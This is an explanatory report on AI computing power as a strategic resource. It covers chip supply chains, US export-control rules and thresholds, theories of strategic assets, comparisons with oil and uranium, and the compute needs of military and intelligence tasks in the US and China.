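# Computing Power as a Strategic Resource: How Great Powers Reason About AI Chips and Technology Leadership

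## What compute is, who makes it and what governments can do about it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), measured as the number of available chips weighted by how much each can do. The relevant chips are AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the H100 and H200 from the American company Nvidia or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. A few companies in a handful of countries design and make them, and the US and Chinese governments both now treat access to them as a matter of national strength. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which of these chips Chinese buyers may have. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gave China's military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons. China has been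 building its own chip industry. Whether either policy makes sense depends a good deal on what the chips do and where they come from.

### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good values for those weights. The developer's computers run examples through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words of text. Nearly all of this work is multiplying numbers and adding the results, and most of the multiplications within a step do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) gives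 this as the reason developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw video games.

Even so, one GPU is far too slow to train a large model. An H100 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁵ operations, a plausible size for a large model. At that peak rate, one H100 would take about 160 years, and ten thousand would take just under six days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

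Inference means running a trained model to produce responses. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations used in training, but the developer has to pay for every answer to every user. A large model's weights often don't fit in one chip's memory, so several chips have to work together on each request. The need for chips therefore grows with the number of users and how much each one asks. Developers also use compute for research experiments, generating artificial training data, and further rounds of training after the first, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The essay also cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

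Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said one of its top chips costs "tens of thousands of dollars" and a single system uses 72 of them, as Fox Business' *AMD CEO says AI demand is 'going through the roof'* (2026) reported. By May 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware and is the source of most public figures on the subject.

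### The supply chain

**Design.** Nvidia leads in AI chip design. Its chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. IAPS put Nvidia's share higher, at 80–95% of the AI chip market in 2025. Part of the difference is probably that Google has mostly used its chips itself or rented them out through its cloud service, so a count of chip sales would miss them. Nvidia's position in future orders looks weaker. Its share of new computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to JPMorgan figures in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. But the rivals that JPMorgan sees catching up, AMD and Google, are also American, so the shift has affected Nvidia's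 lead more than that of the United States.

**Chipmaking machines.** Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. For the finest patterns, they use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very narrow lines with light of a very short wavelength. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. These machines are the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off.

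**Fabrication.** Nvidia owns no factories. It sends its designs to contract manufacturers, called foundries, and mainly to TSMC of Taiwan. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world foundry market at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third with 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for power supplies and household electronics, so they understate how much AI depends on Taiwan. For the most advanced logic chips alone, IAPS puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Competitors cannot quickly reduce that share, because an advanced factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

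**High-bandwidth memory.** AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. Three companies sell nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate*. South Korea's two producers thus hold over four-fifths of the market, though the balance between them is shifting quickly, with SK hynix down from 64% a year earlier. The Chinese company CXMT has made small quantities of HBM3E, one generation behind the newest type, and Chinese chip designers are testing it for products that could appear from 2027, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *삼성 약진에 中 CXMT 진출… HBM시장 요동*. Most forecasters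 had expected US restrictions on chipmaking machines to prevent this. CXMT can't yet mass-produce HBM3E because too many of its chips are faulty.

**Packaging.** A packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a common base, with very dense wiring between them. TSMC also leads in this step, which adds to AI chips' dependence on Taiwan. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (June 2026) named memory and packaging as growing bottlenecks. A shortage of either limits the supply of finished chips, however many processors the foundries can make.

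**Data centres and electricity.** The finished chips go into data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of those chips are in other countries. In January 2026 the world's AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100s, needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). No company dominates power supply as ASML dominates lithography, but China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which gives China the advantage at this step.

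American companies design most of the chips and own most of the data centres, but the steps in between depend heavily on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. A US government that wants to decide who gets AI chips therefore has to extend its controls to its allies' factories.

### How US rules measure a chip

It also has to say which chips it means. US rules draw the line with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

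TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the basic step of AI arithmetic: multiply two numbers and add a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts that step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets normally include the doubling already, so in practice one can take the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiply it by the bit length.

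For the H100, the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The bit length matters because a chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. The H100 does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, but each counts double, so the TPP is the same. When the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Some data sheets also list a faster rate that the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but the definition excludes it.

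The October 2023 rule controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The rule also controls chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. This second test means a designer cannot avoid the controls simply by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones.

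TPP can also describe a whole data centre. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than one in 25,000 of the world's stock. Compute used only to rank or recommend products and content is exempt. The rule's term for such systems is "SI tools". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which US government documents use in place of "artificial intelligence" under Executive Order 14434. It does not mean AI beyond human ability.

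Anyone with a data sheet can calculate a chip's TPP, but it measures only arithmetic, while inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Epoch AI has built an index that accounts for these factors and estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this index, a far wider gap than in peak 8-bit arithmetic. In the year to mid-2026, the inference capacity of the world's stock of chips grew 4.6-fold, while its peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. When Epoch AI tested the index against a real model, however, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated figure. Still, two chips with equal TPP can differ a lot in value to a company with many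 users.

### The tools of policy

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer. To find out whether a licence is needed, the exporter first checks whether the chip meets the thresholds, then where it is going and who will get it. Until November 2026 US rules required a licence for advanced chips bound for about 40 countries. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the rules also required one for chips going anywhere if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which also includes Russia.

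If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the outcome depends largely on its review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits, and under a presumption of approval, it normally agrees. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries and a presumption of approval for most sales to the other countries on the list. A change in review policy can open or close a market even if the technical thresholds stay the same.

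The licence requirement also applies after a chip has left the United States, whether it is resold in a third country or transferred within one. Compliance then depends heavily on what the seller knows about the buyer. Under the November 2026 rule, if a foreign data centre cannot or will not say enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use. Companies have complained about this kind of burden from the start. One commenter on the 2022 controls warned that firms unable to follow the rules would hold back legal exports as a precaution. BIS did not accept that the rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the chip thresholds.

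Governments have other tools besides the licence:

- The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a US licence.
- The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and so reaches chips from a factory in Taiwan.
- A subsidy pays part of the cost of making chips at home, as the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 does.
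- An equity stake makes the government a part-owner of a chipmaker, as the US government became at Intel in 2025.
- A tariff taxes imported chips and so gives foreign makers a reason to move production; in early 2026 Taiwan promised $250 billion of investment in US chipmaking in return for exemptions, according to Prospect.

### The main decisions, 2022–2026

In October 2022 BIS issued its first controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines for China, and in October 2023 it made TPP the test and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more machines, and widened the foreign direct product rule. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises these changes. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing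 worldwide by country tier. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before it was due to take effect, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take its stake in Intel. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 BIS moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, began to control remote access through foreign data centres, and added the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to its licensing requirements, with exceptions for some buyers.

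## What makes a resource strategic, and whether compute qualifies

US officials already talk about compute the way they once talked about fuel. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" a matter of national security, as Defense One (2025) reported. The State Department's Pax Silica initiative aims to secure AI supply chains with allied countries, from minerals to finished infrastructure, according to Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that the 20th century ran on oil and steel and that the 21st would run on "compute and minerals", Decode39 reported. But US governments have called many things strategic, and some of those labels look poor in hindsight, so the word is only useful with a definition that could exclude some resources.

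### A definition

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offered one. In their view an asset is strategic when companies and individual military services, left to themselves, would handle it badly for the nation as a whole, so that the top of government has to step in. They wrote this as a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. For example, a firm that buys a cheap part from the only foreign supplier keeps the savings, while the whole country bears the risk of losing the supply. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

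The factors are multiplied because each is necessary. Suppose, for simplicity, that each is either 0 or 1. The M240 machine gun scores 1 for importance because infantry platoons need it, but 0 for externality because most countries can easily build or buy one, so it scores 0 overall. ITER, the international nuclear fusion project, scores 1 for importance and 1 for externality, because its cost keeps competitors out. But its 35 member nations will share whatever it achieves, so it scores 0 for nationalization. Multiplying ITER's scores gives 0, whereas adding them would give 2 out of 3. Even nuclear weapons can score low, because governments already manage them at the highest level and leave few externalities unaddressed.

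All three factors are matters of degree, and Ding and Dafoe offer no scale for measuring them, so the formula is more a checklist than a calculation. Most of their paper is about the externality. They think it can take several forms, which they call strategic logics.

### Three logics, applied to compute

In the *cumulative* logic, early investment builds barriers that latecomers struggle to cross. Aircraft engines are the standard example, because research is so costly and know-how builds up so slowly that China's defence firms still lagged behind the leading makers despite state support. Chipmaking also fits this logic well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that EUV lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Such advantages usually fade as a technology matures, as they did in steel, but chips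 kept improving so fast that the leaders' experience kept its value. The logic applies less to owning compute, because a country that can buy chips can fill a data centre without decades of practice. The barrier therefore protects Nvidia, TSMC and ASML much more than it protects data-centre operators.

The *infrastructure* logic covers assets whose benefits spread widely through an economy or armed force. Between 1850 and 1890, railways let American workers move, factories grow and food travel, but the railway companies could collect only part of those gains, so they had too little reason to build. Ding and Dafoe consider this the main reason AI is strategic, a view Ding later developed into a theory of adoption. The case is weaker for compute itself. Companies do not obviously invest too little: OpenAI's Stargate project alone involves over $500 billion of planned investment in four years,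 according to Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA in July 2026. The gains also cross borders, since one data centre can serve customers in many countries. The shortfall is easier to see among academics and start-ups, many of whom cannot afford the long contracts that large cloud companies often require, according to the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

The *dependency* logic applies when an essential good has few substitutes and a supply that someone could cut off. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates when the First World War began, and the British blockade kept them from German explosives factories. Compute fits this logic better than it fits the others. An American company orders from TSMC because TSMC makes the best chips, and a Chinese company may prefer Nvidia for much the same reason. Neither has much incentive to pay more for national security. The nationalization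 factor depends on what causes the cut-off. An earthquake in Taiwan would hurt all of TSMC's customers, whereas an export ban is meant to hurt one country. A cut-off also has less effect if the target develops a substitute. Germany learned to make synthetic nitrogen and might otherwise have lost the war much earlier.

The logics can conflict. American companies had about half of the world market for chipmaking machines when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell those machines to China exploits China's dependence, but it also reduces the American makers' revenue and may shift sales to their European and Japanese competitors, who can then build up a lead. Winston Churchill faced a similar conflict over whether to move the British navy from coal to oil. Oil made ships faster and extended their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and had to import its oil from far away.

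### A test on the rivalry with Japan

To see whether the theory would have helped in practice, Ding and Dafoe examined the US response to Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s. Japanese companies were challenging American ones in many fields, and US agencies, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe looked for assets that officials had called strategic without good reason, and for strategic assets that officials had overlooked.

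Some false alarms came from the label "high-tech". The Commerce Department's category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985–1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models that no single country dominated, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which had begun to reduce American dependence on Japan. The real exposure was in a few specialised types, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

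Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked rayon. In November 1988 Avtex, an American clothing company, announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, and the remaining supply would have run out before anyone could certify a replacement. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. The Defense Department had been ranking technologies by how much they contributed to better weapons, and had no way to find out which inputs came from a single source.

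Ding and Dafoe do not claim that these cases prove their theory. They knew how each case turned out, and other forces can outweigh the effects of a diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. Japan's economic troubles, for example, weakened its machine-tool industry and removed the long-term threat anyway. The overlooked cases are stronger evidence than the false alarms, which Ding and Dafoe regard as an easy test because lobbyists and officials use the word "strategic" so freely.

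The machine-tool episode is a reason to look for the particular steps in producing compute that very few firms can perform, such as EUV lithography, and to be wary of controls on "chips" or "AI" in general. The rayon case is a reason to check less prominent inputs too. IAPS notes that TSMC relies on several lesser-known tools and materials that only a few firms supply. Even a government that correctly identifies what is strategic can waste money on the wrong companies or do more damage than the market would have done.

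### Whether governments can control it

Some strategic resources, such as scientific talent, are hard to control. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They were writing about AI regulation in general, including safety rules, but export controls rely on the same properties.

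Large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the building can cover several football fields. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip in use by one user is unavailable to anyone else. An algorithm, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost once someone has published it; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, though a single metric such as TPP can be a poor measure of a chip's worth. Because there are so few suppliers, a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies. The table shows how Sastry and colleagues rated compute, the other inputs and the finished model.

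| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are judgements, and the first column should be read with some caution. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what runs inside it. To learn that, governments would need reports from the owners, which raises privacy problems. Developers may also get better at spreading a training run across many smaller sites. The last row matters too, because a government can control chips tightly and still lose track of the models trained on them. A concentrated supply chain also creates risks for the country imposing the controls. The US government can deny TSMC's best chips to Chinese buyers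 because hardly anyone else can make them, but for the same reason the United States would suffer if Taiwan's factories stopped.

### The comparison with oil

IAPS argues for thinking of compute as the new oil because both are scarce and concentrated, both are useful in war and business, and governments can withhold both. According to its 2025 figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China had 15%, and a flagship Nvidia GPU cost three times as much as five years earlier, adjusted for inflation. As a historical parallel, it cites the 1941 US oil embargo against Japan, which depended on the United States for 80% of its oil. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) also prefer oil to nuclear technology as a comparison, partly because private companies dominate both the oil and compute industries.

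The 1941 oil embargo is a poor guide to how quickly a chip embargo would take effect. Engines burn oil, so an oil embargo causes shortages as soon as reserves run low. A country cut off from new chips still has its old ones, and how long those stay useful is disputed. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, while companies assume five or six in their accounts. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reported that the investment firm Research Affiliates similarly thinks the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years.

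Wear and tear doesn't seem to limit how long chips stay useful. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a US computing centre that replaced fewer than 1% of its H100s a year, and notes that Google kept its last P100s in service until nine years after their launch. Market evidence from 2026 also counts against the shortest estimates. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts running into 2029 for A100s, a 2020 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, and even A100 rents went up, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The rent figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reflect a severe shortage, so old chips could lose value quickly if supply catches up.

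But a chip can keep its rental price and still lose strategic value, because rivals keep adding newer ones. The world's total peak computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a country that began a year with 15% of the total and received no more chips would end it with about 6%. So a chip embargo works mainly by limiting the growth of a country's computing capacity over years. An official who remembers the 1941 oil embargo on Japan might expect a crisis within months and wrongly conclude that the controls had failed when none came. A strategic reserve also makes much less sense for chips than for oil, because stored chips would sit idle while newer models overtook them.

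Oil has to be delivered to the engine that burns it, but a company can rent compute in another country over the internet, so it is harder to tell from shipping records who benefits from compute. Hours of compute also differ in value depending on the chip and the task. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some inference runs best on Nvidia's newest systems, while older H100s can be the best value for training. The *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends financial markets for compute, modeled on spot and forward markets for commodities, and these would have to account for such differences.

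The biggest difference between oil and chips is where a lead comes from. A country's oil comes from its geology, and it stays in the ground if the owner refuses to sell. A lead in chips lasts only as long as engineers keep improving the product, and sales pay for much of that work. Turning away a large customer costs the seller some of that money and gives the customer a stronger reason to develop its own chips. The size of these effects has to be measured, but people who think of chips as a deposit to guard tend to ignore them.

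### The comparison with uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking where the chips are and keeping them from "rogue actors". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same parallel to argue for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a treaty on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

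Sastry and colleagues compare AI computing to uranium enrichment, with chips corresponding to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and data to uranium. In both cases, a long and expensive process that outsiders might be able to monitor yields something with peaceful and harmful uses. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Uranium ore turned out to be plentiful and widespread.

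Uranium is much easier to detect than chips, though. It is radioactive, so border guards can find it with instruments, and centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can pick up some distance away. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that AI has no obvious equivalent. Policymakers therefore probably can't rely on nuclear-style inspections to catch smuggled chips.

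The products differ even more. Someone with the design of a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material, whereas someone with a trained model's weights can skip the training and needs far less compute to run the model. Chip controls cannot recover weights that a developer has released or a thief has copied. Nuclear regulators can also watch for the amount of enriched uranium needed for one bomb and estimate how long a country would take to produce it, but there is no agreed equivalent for compute.

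AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the whole approach because AI is a general-purpose technology. Sastry and colleagues concede that capable models have far more uses than enriched uranium. Officials who think in nuclear terms may treat ordinary business computing as proliferation and require businesses to prove that theirs is harmless.

In the CEPA essay, Rostoum uses the comparison more narrowly and more convincingly, likening the allocation of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to military basing rights or nuclear cooperation agreements, in which access comes with conditions. When the US government considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more Nvidia chips a year, the talks were about where the chips would be, who would operate them and what the Emirates would owe in return.

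## The military and intelligence value of compute

Attaching conditions to chips, as in the talks with the Emirates, makes most sense if the chips have military value. The US government argues, roughly, that some military and intelligence tasks need advanced AI or large simulations, which take a lot of compute, and that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would use compute from the commercial market for them. It concludes that the United States should keep that compute out of Chinese hands. Even if the premises are true, denial might fail, or its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. The premise that military tasks take a lot of compute also needs qualification, because a handful of chips is enough for many of them.

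### The reasons in the US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its October 2022 controls by what China could do with faster data processing. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) later summarised the bureau's reasoning that China could use it to modernise its forces, "improve calculations in weapons design and testing" and violate human rights through mass surveillance. In October 2023 BIS put more weight on AI. It argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance tools, and that China wanted them to help it reach its goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". By December 2024 BIS was also warning that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction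 and support powerful cyberattacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, again lists weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons first among its reasons. The rest are digital: "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation". The list omits surveillance, which had been prominent since 2022. BIS also gives running advanced models as much weight as training them, whereas in 2023 it mentioned their deployment only briefly. It also now distinguishes between uses, exempting recommendation systems because, in its view, they "do not pose the same national security threat".

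In these statements, BIS names uses of compute but does not estimate how much each one requires. Those estimates matter because controls on large data centres do little to restrict a task that can run on one server.

### How much compute the tasks need

Public figures are scarce. The best clues come from Chinese purchase records and from some arithmetic.

Nuclear and missile simulations use compute to model physics rather than to train or run AI models. The computer divides a warhead, or the air around a missile, into small cells and calculates how each cell affects its neighbours over many tiny time steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be halved too, so the work grows about 16-fold. Weapons designers can therefore always use more compute, but they can also get useful results with little. In April 2026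 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, paid 375,000 yuan (about $53,000) for computing services with at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Reuters found the contract, The Straits Times reported in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

The exascale supercomputers that BIS worried about in 2023 perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, normally on the 64-bit numbers used for precise physics calculations. An H100 performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so an exascale machine built from H100s would need about 15,000 of them.

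Some cyber work doesn't involve AI. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force sought servers with A100-class chips that could run Hashcat, a password-cracking program, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Hashcat scrambles guesses and compares the results with stolen, scrambled passwords. Each guess is independent of the others, so a unit can spread the work over all its chips, including old ones.

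Adapting an AI model for hacking takes more compute. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, to be used for fine-tuning (further training an existing model on specialised material) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks). Eight H200s running at their peak 8-bit rate for seven months could do about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is 3% of a 10²⁵-operation training run, which is plenty to specialise a model but far too little to train a large one from scratch. Using the model against many targets then requires inference, and the compute needed grows with the number of targets and how long the model works on each.

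Intelligence analysis also relies mostly on inference, and the compute it needs grows with the amount of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. A model that picks out vehicles or ships is much smaller than a large language model, so each image takes little compute to process, but armed forces collect far more images than Maxar does.

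Planning staffs mainly want language models that can read reports, answer questions and compare courses of action. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run two Chinese language models, the larger with 70 billion weights, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, describe the request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

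A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. Processing one token of input text, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion. Even at a tenth of their peak rate on 16-bit numbers, sixteen H100s could process about a billion tokens a day, the equivalent of several thousand books. The computing power needed rises steeply if the model is larger, reasons at length before it answers, or simulates thousands of versions of a plan.

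Autonomous weapons need data centres mostly for training, which often happens in a simulator where virtual drones fly a mission again and again. A drone whose radio link an enemy might jam has to run its model on board. An H100, which draws up to 700 watts, would be impractical to carry, so the drone uses small, low-power chips for inference. Controlling a swarm from the ground also requires inference, but a few servers may be able to handle it.

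In most of these cases, the greatest expense is initially training the general model, which a military avoids if it obtains a finished one. The military may therefore depend on a country's largest data centres without owning or renting any of them.

### American forces and frontier models

US forces already rely on commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By then Anthropic's model Claude was available on classified networks through the data company Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon.

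Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone footage, and people are supposed to check them. The software then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by criteria such as distance and time to strike, and an officer can order the attack from the same screen. Language models let users question the system in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. NATO allies and parts of the US intelligence community also use Maven. CSIS estimated that the total number of users had reached about 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claimed growth rate.

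Maven's biggest test was the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, by the White House's count. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An unnamed official at the US agency for satellite intelligence said image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast, and language models had made it five times faster again.

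Most of these figures come from officials or companies with a stake in the programme, and they measure speed rather than accuracy. On the first day of the war, a US missile strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, was now a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. But Klare cites analysts who fear that reviewers with less and less time will approve whatever the software proposes.

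A contract dispute in 2026 showed how much the Pentagon depended on a single supplier. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. It said the technology would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", as quoted in Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

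Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Some Pentagon staff and contractors had not wanted the change, and had told Reuters that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives (Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*). The US military could replace one of its most important models within months because several other American companies had trained models of similar quality. In that sense, its advantage comes more from the whole industry's compute than from any one model.

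A country can have plenty of compute without its military being able to use it well. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, within five months of its launch, but one US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's inability to run agents or work inside an email inbox, which more chips would not have fixed.

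### What the Chinese military has sought and bought

Much of the public evidence on China comes from documents in which PLA units ask companies for bids or announce the winners. These documents show what the units wanted and who agreed to supply it, but they do not prove that any chips arrived.

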